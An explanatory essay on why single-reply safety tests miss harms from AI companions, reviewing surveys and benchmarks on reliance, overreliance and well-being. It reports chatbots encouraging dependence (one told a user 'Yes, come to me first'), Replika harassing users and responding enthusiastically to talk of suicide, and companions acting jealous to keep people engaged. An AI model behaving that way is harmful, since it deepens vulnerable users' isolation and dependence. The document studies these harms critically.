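# Judging AI harms by the role a system plays in someone's life

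## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its role in someone's life?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, to help with work and homework and, less often, for company or comfort. Safety testers mostly grade the chatbots' replies. Since about 2024, some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued that testers should also ask what role a chatbot plays in the user's life. The same reply might be harmless to someone who treats the chatbot as a game but damaging to someone who no longer listens to any other adviser.

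Two invented users, Ruth and Owen, open the same chatbot app at about nine every evening and get the same message: "I missed you today. Tell me everything." Ruth is writing a serial with two friends, and the message is a line from a character the chatbot plays, a lighthouse keeper's widow. Ruth pastes the best lines into a document that the three friends argue over at weekends. Owen stopped seeing his friends in the spring and now asks the chatbot before every decision he makes, even whether to answer his sister's texts.

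### Role, persona and intended use

A system's *role* is the function it serves in a person's life, including what it replaces and how much the person depends on it. For Ruth, the system is something like a toy and replaces perhaps an hour of television. For Owen, it is an adviser and his main source of company.

The *persona*, the character that the system presents, is the same for Ruth and Owen, so it can't explain the difference between them. It can also change without changing the role. Owen could switch the system from an affectionate voice to a brisk one and still ask it about his sister. *Role-play*, which is also distinct from role, is conversation in which the user speaks as a character in a story, as Ruth does. It can mislead researchers who look for signs of dependence in chat logs, because a line written for a character need not reflect the writer's own state of mind. For this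 reason, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of storytelling from their study of conversations donated by users of two companion apps. They would have excluded Ruth's conversations on the same grounds, but not Owen's.

A system's *intended use*, which is what its maker says it is for, only partly determines the role it plays in someone's life. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues give the example of a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it. They add that a single user may treat one assistant as a secretary at some times and as a coach or confidant at others. A system can therefore have several roles in one person's life and shift between them within an evening.

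The market divides roughly by intended use, but some people use general-purpose products as companions. Companies build *companion apps*, such as Replika and Character.AI, for ongoing social or romantic conversation, and they sell *general-purpose assistants*, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for many tasks. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum, with over 75,000 members, about romantic relationships with AI, mostly with ChatGPT. The researchers also surveyed 43 people who had such companions and interviewed 13, five of whom also had human partners. Because they recruited from enthusiasts' communities, the study shows that such relationships exist but not how common they are.

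*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an American survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, has a broader sample. Among adults who used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those figures count use for any purpose, so they don't prove that respondents confided in ChatGPT. Asked to describe the relationship in their own words, some respondents compared AI to a calculator and one called it "my best friend". Another, whose answer was the hardest to classify, used AI to vent suicidal feelings but added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." A system can evidently play an important role in the life of someone who would deny having any bond with it.

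### Reliance, overreliance, harm and displacement

Four more terms describe what may follow once a system has a role, but they are not stages of a decline.

*Reliance* means turning to an AI system repeatedly for help, comfort or decisions. Suppose Ruth often spends ten minutes after the night's chapter telling the chatbot about her mother's illness, feels calmer, and then rings a friend. She relies on the chatbot, and nothing has gone wrong.

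*Overreliance* is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's own judgment. Owen's habit of asking before each decision fits this definition. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have a fairly clear threshold, since they can say a user relies too much when the user accepts a wrong output. Comfort has no equivalent wrong answer, and a threshold based on amount would require somebody to decide how much emotional support from a machine is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look at how the person relies on the system, and consider whether the person has trouble stopping or hands over important judgments.

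*Relational harm* is a bad outcome that arises within or through a person's relationship with an AI system. Overreliance does not always lead to it. Owen may ask compulsively and still get sensible advice, do well at work and feel fine, with no damage that anyone could yet identify. Relational harm can also occur without overreliance. If the company replaced the model that plays the lighthouse keeper's widow and the character's manner changed, Ruth might grieve for weeks, even though she had never depended on the character. Manzini and colleagues describe a similar case on a larger scale, in which Replika users expressed distress on social media after the company withdrew some of their companions' features.

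Overreliance and relational harm are hardest to tell apart when a person's judgment is affected. If Owen can no longer make up his mind unaided, most people would call that a harm, whatever comes of it. Nguyen and colleagues use "overreliance" for how someone relies on a system and "relational harm" for what happens as a result. The division is somewhat artificial in cases like Owen's, but it lets researchers count how often the two occur together. They couldn't do that if a single definition covered both.

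*Displacement* is the loss of time with people, or of help from them, because an AI system has taken their place. This is a causal claim, and Owen's case doesn't establish it. His evenings with the chatbot may have replaced time with his friends, or he may have quarrelled with them in March and downloaded the app in May, when he had already stopped seeing them. His calendar would look much the same either way. One respondent in the Elon survey, isolated by poor health, relied heavily on AI to meet social needs, but it may not have displaced anyone. Displacement also isn't always bad for the person. Ruth might skip a weekly quiz that bored her in order to write.

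Attachment, frequent use and intimacy are therefore not harms by definition. Each may accompany harm, but whether it does has to be investigated. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, observe that frequent use does not by itself make a relationship. People in the UK spend almost five hours a day on their mobile phones, but the phone connects them to other people and is seldom a partner in its own right. Time spent also does not distinguish Ruth's case from Owen's, since either could use a chatbot for an hour a day.

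The usual kind of safety test is *output-level evaluation*, which judges a system by grading its replies to set prompts, without knowledge of who receives them. An evaluator writes a list of prompts, including some requests for dangerous help such as instructions for self-harm, runs them through the model and checks each reply against a rule, such as whether the model refused or whether the reply would help somebody do harm. The method is easy to repeat, allows comparison between models, and suits dangers contained in a single reply, such as a recipe for poison. The nine o'clock message would get the same grade, presumably a pass, for both Ruth and Owen. Critics object that some harms build up only across many acceptable replies.

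### How many people use chatbots for company or support

The most careful figures for American adults come from a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half (49%) used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. One in ten had used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. Companionship was rarer, at 4%, according to *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey.

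The Elon survey, from May 2026, produced a much larger figure, counting 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from its definition, which included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One was to amuse or entertain oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's 4%. When asked whether their chatbot was a friend, 31% of the group said yes, 53% said no, and most of the rest said it was more complicated than that. Stronger attachment was rarer, with 11% of the group, or about 3% of internet-using adults, preferring to talk to AI than to friends or family.

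Figures for young people vary more. The lowest come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Canada, a University of Ottawa project found that about 21% of Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, according to Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students*. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 37% of those who use AI discuss feelings or personal problems with it, which is just under a third of all the children. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third used AI "as a companion", as the journalist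 Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

A survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, produced a much higher figure than any of these. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or worry. The same article quotes a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The survey's category is broad enough to include a boy like him, though few people would call ChatGPT his companion.

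The share of young people who use chatbots for company or support is probably between one in eight and one in three, depending on what counts, and among adults it is closer to one in ten. But these figures measure only use, which is a small part of a system's role in someone's life. Gallup's researchers caution that their data cannot show whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. Common Sense Media came a little closer to measuring dependence by asking children how hard it would be to give up AI for a month. Of those who use AI, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard, and among daily users 42% did. Their answers still don't distinguish children who would miss help with homework from those who would miss a confidant.

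### Where the idea came from

People have worried about attachment to chatbots since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk alone to ELIZA, the early chatbot he had created. In a 2024 paper, Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's AI research arms, developed the narrower idea that a system should be judged by its relationship with a user. They asked what would make a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate, and deliberately set a low standard. A relationship meets it if it is not inappropriate, which leaves people free to decide what else they want from it.

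They started from human relationships. Ethical traditions suggest that a decent relationship brings some benefit, leaves room for personal growth, respects autonomy and involves care for the other's needs. From these values they derived four risks: that an assistant causes direct emotional or physical harm, limits the user's development, exploits emotional dependence, or makes people materially dependent without a matching commitment from the company behind it. Owen's evenings raise at least the second of these risks. But they stressed that the norms for human relationships vary with the role. We tell a therapist things we would not tell a shopkeeper. There is no obvious rule for designing an assistant that can act as both, and they doubted that existing safety evaluations suited anything so open-ended.

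Two papers took this further in February 2025. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) ties good design to the social role that an AI "is meant to emulate or occupy". Different roles carry different norms. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee but not the reverse, and a teacher owes a pupil things that a neighbour doesn't. The quoted phrase covers both intended and actual roles without separating them, but a system may have a role in Owen's life that nobody intended.

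Kirk and colleagues (Iason Gabriel is an author of both this paper and the 2024 one) brought the argument into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what they ought to do. Alignment work commonly specifies what people want and then checks whether the system delivers it. This assumes that those wants are stable and exist before the interaction starts. That may not hold in a long relationship, because the system's replies help form the preferences by which the user then judges them. Kirk and colleagues call the resulting problem *socioaffective alignment*, which concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting that it and its user create together, where each influences the other over time.

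They hold that a relationship with a machine is significant because the user perceives it as one, whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to that perception. Three features contribute to the perception: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither could be replaced without loss, and past exchanges shape later ones. Many of the people Lee and colleagues studied clearly felt that their companion was irreplaceable. When a model update changed it, some wrote instructions to restore its old behaviour or moved it to another company's platform. The case of the Elon respondent who vented suicidal feelings but felt no relationship suggests that perception, though a good guide to attachment, is a weaker guide to the role a system plays.

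If the relationship has shaped what Owen wants, his satisfaction with it is poor evidence that it is good for him, and an evaluator has some reason to look past it. Yet an evaluator who discounts what users say about their own lives can end up overruling people who have chosen well. In a small example of resistance to being discounted, the communities that Lee and colleagues worked with disliked even the word "user", because they felt it belittled their experience. Kirk and colleagues look to basic psychological needs, including autonomy and connection with other people, for a standard that doesn't depend on momentary preference. By that standard Owen's case looks worrying and Ruth's does not, but only to someone who knows about the friends, the sister and the story.

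## Why can tests of single replies miss this kind of harm?

A grader who sees only the nine o'clock message knows nothing about Owen's friends or Ruth's serial. Even tests for emotional attachment have this problem. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is one such test, based on Reddit posts about AI companionship. It lists 31 things that attached users do, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and uses 368 messages, written by language models, in which a user does one of them. Four chatbot models answered each message once. A fifth model rated how far each answer encouraged companionship and how far it kept a boundary, for example by pointing the user towards other people.

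All four models encouraged companionship more than they kept boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most of all and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user told the chatbot that it was the only one who truly understood them, OpenAI's o3-mini included "I'm here anytime" in its answer. The benchmark is a reasonable way to compare models' habits. But that answer would not harm a user who wrote the message in a grateful mood on the way out to dinner, whereas it could harm Owen, who might take up the offer every night.

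### The argument

The harm a reply does depends on the reply, the person who receives it, that person's history with the system, and who or what else they could turn to. An output-level score depends only on the reply. If the same reply does different amounts of harm in two cases, both still get the same score, which must be wrong for at least one of them. A more sophisticated grader would have the same problem, because the missing information isn't in the reply.

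The logic is hard to fault, so the dispute is about how often such pairs of cases occur. If they are rare, testers miss little by ignoring them. Ruth and Owen are invented, so their example can't show how common such pairs are.

A grader who doesn't know the user in effect grades for an average one. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of this in *Safe for Whom?*, which looks at advice about money and health. They put questions modelled on Reddit posts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked people with professional experience in finance or healthcare to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it could see. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With one, the same answers scored about 3, or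 "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients, and between 5 and 6 for the least vulnerable.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their AI judge against human experts, and a judge that reads a list of debts and illnesses may mark an answer down partly because the list is alarming. They also studied advice, not companionship, though comfort probably depends on a person's circumstances at least as much as mortgage advice does.

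### Small effects that add up

Tests of single replies can miss harm that builds up over many replies. If Owen tells the chatbot that he is too tired for a friend's birthday, "It's fine to stay in tonight" is sensible advice. It is much less sensible as the answer to eleven invitations in a row, but a grader who sees one reply at a time would pass it every time. Nguyen and colleagues argue more generally that support may be appropriate once and still strengthen overreliance if it repeatedly encourages someone to withdraw from other people.

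Some behaviour also doesn't appear until a conversation is under way, as Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Evidence for this comes from an earlier benchmark, AnthroBench, which looked for 14 human-like behaviours in five-turn conversations (a turn is one message and its reply). Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) report in *CoMPASS* that for nine of the 14, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a test that stopped at one reply would miss those instances.

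The user's habits can change too. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes path dependence, in which each comforting conversation makes the next more likely. Support from a chatbot is reliably good and takes no effort, so going back to friends, who may be busy or in a bad mood, comes to feel harder. If this is right, the quality of a reply can contribute to the harm.

### Averages that hide a minority

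Another way is for the reply to help most people and hurt a few. Suppose that a company tries out a warmer style of reply and can somehow measure its effect on every user's well-being. The style adds 1 point for 95% of users and removes 10 points for the other 5%. The mean effect is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45,

so the new style passes a test of averages while harming one user in twenty. The median user gains a full point, which looks even better. In a service with a million users, 50,000 would be much worse off. With gains and losses of these sizes, the mean stays positive until the harmed share reaches one in eleven.

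Someone could reasonably defend the new style because the total gain exceeds the total loss, but this trades some people's well-being for that of others, and a company that looks only at the mean makes the trade without noticing. Splitting the results by type of user would reveal the loss if the company knew which split to make. If the 5% are people who, like Owen, have recently lost touch with their friends, a split by age and sex may not find them. Output-level evaluation is even less able to detect the loss than this imaginary company, because it doesn't measure any users.

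### What the person stops doing

Some harms consist in what a person no longer does. Suppose Owen would once have called his sister about a problem at work, but now asks a chatbot instead. The chatbot's reply may be kind and accurate, and its advice may even be better than his sister's. A grader who reads only that reply would find nothing wrong with it, and couldn't tell that Owen has lost a phone call with his sister and some practice at making up his own mind.

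A person's alternatives matter most here. The same conversation might be the best part of the day for someone who had nobody to ring.

Testers can partly fix the other two failures. Longer tests can catch effects that add up over time, and tests with a range of user profiles can catch effects on some users that don't show up in an average. But neither kind of test would show that a user didn't make a phone call they would otherwise have made.

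### Looking for the harm in the system

A rival approach starts with the system and catalogues what it does wrong. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest such catalogue for a companion app. It draws on 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users posted on the app's main Reddit forum between 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers classified 2,000 of the excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o classified the rest. About 29% contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which the paper divides into six kinds.

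| Kind of behaviour | Share of harmful instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user says stop |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user mentions a bullied daughter |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Telling a user "You're a failure" |
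| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Treating drug use as fun |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has watched someone in secret |

Zhang and colleagues also classified the AI's part in each harm by who started the behaviour and how directly the AI took part. A *perpetrator* starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting the user. An *instigator* raises the idea and leaves the act to the user. A *facilitator* helps with something the user started, as when Replika offered to help a user who wanted to drink heavily. An *enabler* approves of what the user is doing or fails to object. The researchers call these "roles", but they mean the AI's part in causing a harm. Replika could be an enabler in this sense for both Ruth and Owen while being a toy for one and an adviser for the other.

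The catalogue is good evidence that these behaviours occurred, but weaker evidence of how often. Users chose which screenshots to post, so the 29% is not a rate for Replika conversations in general. Many posts did not record how the user felt, so the researchers counted behaviour that could do harm as well as behaviour that had upset someone. Screenshots are also better at capturing a brief incident, such as an insult, than a gradual change, such as a slow retreat from one's friends. The newest excerpts are more than three years old, from a time when chatbots were much cruder.

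Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, look for lasting traits instead of incidents. They analyse four traits in detail and another fourteen briefly, linking each to possible causes and harms. One of the four, which they call high attachment anxiety, is when a companion acts jealous or needy because its user spends time with other people. A company might train its product to keep people talking, the product might learn to protest when they leave, and users might then see less of their friends to avoid the protests. The other three traits are that a relationship with a companion has no natural end, that the company may shut the product down, and that users feel protective of their companions. Knox and colleagues present most of these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

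A system can cause harm that does not appear in its replies. Shutting down a chatbot can cause grief even if the chatbot writes nothing, and no single reply shows that a user's relationship with it lacks an ending.

Knox and colleagues' definition of harm also makes the approach less of a rival than it first appears. A companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The traits belong to the system, but to decide whether one of them has harmed Owen, an investigator would need to know how his year would have gone otherwise, and that depends on his friends and his sister as much as on the chatbot.

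### Longer tests with simulated users

Since 2025, several groups have tried to address this problem by having one AI model play a user and converse with the model under test. This lets them vary the person and the history cheaply, without putting anyone at risk.

For CoMPASS, Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play four people, including Jamie, a computer science student worried about an exam, and Ray, a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. In conversations of up to 12 turns, the simulated user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, grows attached to it, hands decisions over to it, or does all three. In the attachment condition, Ray starts by expressing appreciation that goes beyond the chatbot's usefulness and ends by treating it as one of the most important relationships in his life. In a control condition, he does none of this. The researchers tested eight models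 that were free to consumers in April 2026, in 800 conversations. Two AI judges scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the user.

According to the main judge, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, encouraged the user significantly more under all three pressures than in the control condition. Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. Another Grok model told a user who was handing over decisions, "Yes, come to me first". Models from the same company behaved more like each other than like models of similar size from other companies, which suggests that the companies' training choices matter more than size.

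But the two judges used the scale very differently. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, gave a score of 0 on 52% of turns, while GPT-5.2 did so on 9%. The highest-scoring model's score was seven times the lowest under Claude Sonnet 4, but only 2.4 times under GPT-5.2. In 7 of 24 comparisons, the judges disagreed about whether pressure had raised or lowered a model's score. They agreed almost perfectly on the ranking of the models, so the ranking looks fairly solid, but the sizes of the scores do not. The agreement also gives some reassurance about bias, since a Claude model played the user, acted as main judge and put the Claude models at the safer end.

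ImpactBench is broader, with 809 measures that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues assembled from 26 benchmarks. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations, using matched teenage and adult versions of each scenario. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority view matched the AI judge's verdict in 83.3% of cases. Repeated flattery can be detected within six turns, but a user would hardly form a habit in that time.

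Other groups test finished products. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) sent simulated users to the real Replika app and collected 1,674 dialogues. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish and American English, includes a measure of whether the chatbot fosters dependency. It also gives the example of a chatbot that passes fixed tests but keeps repeating one emergency number to a user who is asking for any other option.

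All of these tests are limited because they use simulated users, who can't be harmed. In CoMPASS, the model that plays Ray is instructed to keep escalating even when the chatbot urges him to talk to real people, and never to let him have a realisation or turning point. This puts every chatbot under similar pressure, but it also means that the replies can't make Ray better or worse. The test can therefore measure how a chatbot treats someone who is becoming dependent, but finding out whether its replies make people dependent requires experiments that give real people warmer or cooler chatbots.

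Ray also has no life outside the conversation. Weeks pass only when the model playing him writes that they have, and he has no real friends he could stop calling. Singh and colleagues note that the known cases of serious harm often involved months of daily use, and they suspect that 12-turn tests understate the problem. In one 36-turn trial, a Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved".

Simulated users may not converse much like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people using AI agents to carry out tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models did not reliably imitate people better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending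 on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Neither study looked at companionship, where users are presumably harder to imitate than retail customers.

### Objections

Some replies would be bad for nearly anyone. When one user told Replika about wanting to jump off a tall building, it replied with enthusiasm, and a tester can fail that reply without knowing anything else about the user. Such replies are rarer than the table above might suggest, because Zhang and colleagues found that most of the physical aggression took place in role-play, and Ruth may well want her lighthouse keeper's widow to threaten somebody. The rest are serious enough that testers should keep looking for them. The argument about Ruth and Owen doesn't excuse a system that fails such a test, but it does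 give testers a reason to keep examining a system that passes.

A more practical objection is that companies control what their chatbots write but not how their users live. No company can make Owen's friends ring him, for example. CoMPASS partly supports this objection, since the differences it reports between companies suggest that developers can change how a chatbot responds to attachment. Knox and colleagues also address their recommendations to makers, who could design companions to welcome news of a user's friends and could publish a plan for shutting the product down.

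But a company needs to measure more than it can directly change. A drug company controls only the pill, but it still has to find out what happens to the patients. If a chatbot began urging Owen every evening to see his friends, its replies would score well on most of these benchmarks. Only evidence about Owen would show whether he went or got annoyed and switched to another app.

One objection is that the grader only needs to read more, and this is largely right, at least for telling Owen and Ruth apart. A month of Owen's messages would probably mention his sister's texts and the invitations he turned down, while Ruth's would mention lighthouses often. In the companion-app conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 63.2% contained some sign of overreliance, but only 9.8% of the users' turns did. Reading a whole conversation would therefore often reveal signs that someone reading one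 random turn would usually miss.

Harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations. It may be fairly rare, or people may seldom describe the harm to the chatbot involved.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether a few facts about the user would be enough. They added as many as five, such as income or debts, to each question and had the models answer again. For highly vulnerable clients, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score from a judge who had not seen the profile. People said they would disclose nearly the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, so unwillingness to share important facts doesn't explain the gap. A month of conversation would supply far more than five facts, but Owen might never mention that his friends used to come round on Fridays, since he has no particular reason to tell a chatbot about something that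 has stopped happening.

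## How can a system's role be identified, and does it predict well-being?

To find out what role the chatbot plays in Owen's life, an investigator could ask him why he mainly uses it, ask him to describe the relationship in his own words, or read his conversations. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University used all three methods on users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Their study, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

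They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the app for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. About half had used it for more than a year, and 60% were in a romantic relationship. A subgroup of 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions, containing 464,687 messages. (An earlier draft counted 244 donors and 413,509 messages.)

### Three answers about the same users

The multiple-choice question asked respondents to pick one main purpose. The options included productivity (getting help or information), entertainment, curiosity and companionship, the researchers' term for a social purpose. Respondents also described their relationship with the characters in a few keywords, which GPT-4o sorted into the same four categories. Someone who wrote "friend and tool" counted under both companionship and productivity. For the conversations, one language model summarised each session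 in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o assigned the summary to a single category. A donor's score was the share of their sessions classified as companionship.

The three measures gave very different results. According to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, a news article about the study, just under 12% of respondents chose companionship as their main purpose. Slightly over half used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" in their descriptions. More than 80% of the donated sessions focused on emotional and social support.

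Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The survey percentages are shares of people, whereas the 80% is a share of sessions, and only a fifth of respondents donated any. Donors chose which sessions to hand over. They were also more often single, more comfortable confiding in chatbots and lower in well-being than the other respondents. (The study's supplement says in its text that donors used the app more intensely, but its regression table shows the opposite.)

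The multiple-choice answer and the keywords can also differ without either being wrong, because someone can open the app mainly for fun and still call a character a friend. The keyword measure was generous in counting companionship, since GPT-4o was instructed to include a pet or companion even when the user was speaking figuratively. It had to count the word "assistant" as productivity. Owen, who thinks of himself as asking for advice, might well choose "productivity" and then write "assistant". Only his conversations would suggest that the chatbot is also his main source of company.

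Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's sorting more than 90% of the time, so it applied the definitions much as people would. The definitions are a weaker point, because the companionship option covered both seeing a chatbot as human-like company and using one "to strengthen social interactions with other people". A user who rehearses small talk before a party and one who no longer goes to parties could both choose it. None of the four categories records what the chatbot replaces or how much the person depends on it.

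### Companionship and well-being

The researchers measured well-being as a person's average score, from 1 to 7, on six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. They estimated how well-being varied with companionship use among people who were alike in age, gender, relationship status, time on the app and intensity of use.

| How the researchers identified companionship | How common it was | Coefficient for well-being (95% confidence interval) |
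|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, from a list | Just under 12% of respondents | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Relationship in the user's own words | Slightly over 50% of respondents | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Donated conversations | More than 80% of sessions | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

Companionship was associated with lower well-being whichever method the researchers used. The paper calls the coefficients standardised, but the models' constants, mostly around 4.5, suggest that well-being was left on its seven-point scale. If so, people who chose companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower than other users. The gap between single and partnered users in the same model was almost identical, at 0.47. The coefficient for conversations is harder to compare with the other two because it is based on the share of a donor's sessions rather than a yes-or-no classification.

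Knowing the role doesn't let anyone predict a particular person's well-being with much confidence. The model with the multiple-choice answer explained about 14% of the variation between respondents, including the contribution of age, relationship status and its other variables. A model that replaced companionship with the number of relatives and friends a person could confide in explained 27%. Some of that improvement arises because the well-being score itself includes loneliness and support. Still, an investigator who could ask Owen only one question would probably learn more about his well-being by asking whom he can talk to than by asking what he uses the chatbot for.

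### Intense users who were doing well

Across the whole survey, people who used the app more intensely reported higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.27. This complicates treating heavy use as a warning sign, but it is less surprising given how the researchers measured intensity. Only one of the scale's seven items asked about time per day. Others asked whether chatting was part of the person's routine, whether they would be sorry if the characters disappeared, and whether they were proud to tell people about using them. Stanford notes that intense users who felt pride or found the activity meaningful scored well.

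Pride probably isn't the whole explanation, because the results hardly changed when the researchers separated behaviour from attitudes. But the link didn't appear among the people who donated conversations, whose coefficient was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the survey's written answers suggest who the contented users might be. One respondent used the characters in games of Dungeons & Dragons and said they made the game more enjoyable for the human players too, much as Ruth's widow does for her friends. Another called the app "just a casual hobby". At the other extreme, a respondent wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore".

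Whether intense use went with higher well-being also depended on the person's main purpose. The researchers' model can be written, leaving out the background variables, as

well-being = constant − 0.40C + 0.30I − 0.31(C × I),

where C is 1 for people who chose companionship and 0 for everyone else, and I is intensity, with 0 as the average. For people with other purposes, each extra unit of intensity went with a rise of 0.30 in well-being. For companionship users the change was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically nothing. The paper describes this as a stronger negative association between companionship and well-being among intense users, which is correct, since the gap between the groups widens. But it widens because the other users look better off at higher intensity. Intense companionship users reported about the same well-being as light ones.

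Self-disclosure, measured by how comfortable people felt telling characters personal things, followed a different pattern. Among people using characters for purposes other than companionship, greater comfort went with very slightly higher well-being (0.08). Among companionship users, it went with noticeably lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Studies of confiding in people usually find the opposite. One possible reason is that people in trouble have more to confide. In the donated chats, 60.8% of the highly personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

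Both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship from the list. When the researchers identified companionship from keywords instead, neither intensity nor self-disclosure detectably changed the association between companionship and well-being.

People with larger offline networks reported higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.51, about twice the one for intensity in the same model (0.25). People with fewer confidants were somewhat more likely to use the app for companionship. The researchers found no sign that characters made up for missing friends, since companionship did not look less harmful, let alone helpful, among people with few friends.

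Network size and intensity did interact, with a coefficient of −0.11. The paper takes this to mean that having more friends went with a smaller gain in well-being among people who used the app intensely, perhaps because the app takes time from those friendships. But the interaction also means that intensity went with a larger gain among people with few friends. The coefficient for intensity is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 for people whose networks are one unit below average and 0.14 for those whose networks are one unit above. Stanford reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. Such people did score below average, but according to these figures they scored higher than people with equally small networks who used the app less.

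The researchers surveyed each person only once, so these coefficients can't show cause. Talking to characters for company might make people unhappy, or unhappy people might look for company there. A bereavement might lead to both. The paper acknowledges that it can't establish cause, though Stanford's article claims that confiding in chatbots made some people feel worse. To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly, as another study of Character.AI users did over 12 months.

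### Fiction that carries real feeling

Role-play complicates every method that relies on reading conversations. Suppose Ruth gives her heroine a mother in hospital and writes, in the heroine's voice, that she can't face another visit. The line could be pure invention, or it could be the only place where Ruth admits how she feels about her own mother's illness.

The Stanford researchers instructed the language model they used to detect self-disclosure to ignore what users said as fictional characters, but to count real thoughts and experiences that users shared within a role-play. This rule is sensible but often hard to apply, because the text doesn't show which statements are real.

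The summaries in the study's supplement show how uncertain a system's role can be. In one session that the model classified as emotional and social support, the user asks a wise being for help to overcome timidity, carry on a legacy and find a way through "an ongoing conflict", which reads like the plot of a fantasy novel. In another, classified as romantic role-play, the user seeks reassurance about personal struggles and self-doubt, and may be sincere. In a third, the user describes experiences of making and selling methamphetamine. This could be a confession or a scene from a crime drama, and confusing the two would be a serious mistake.

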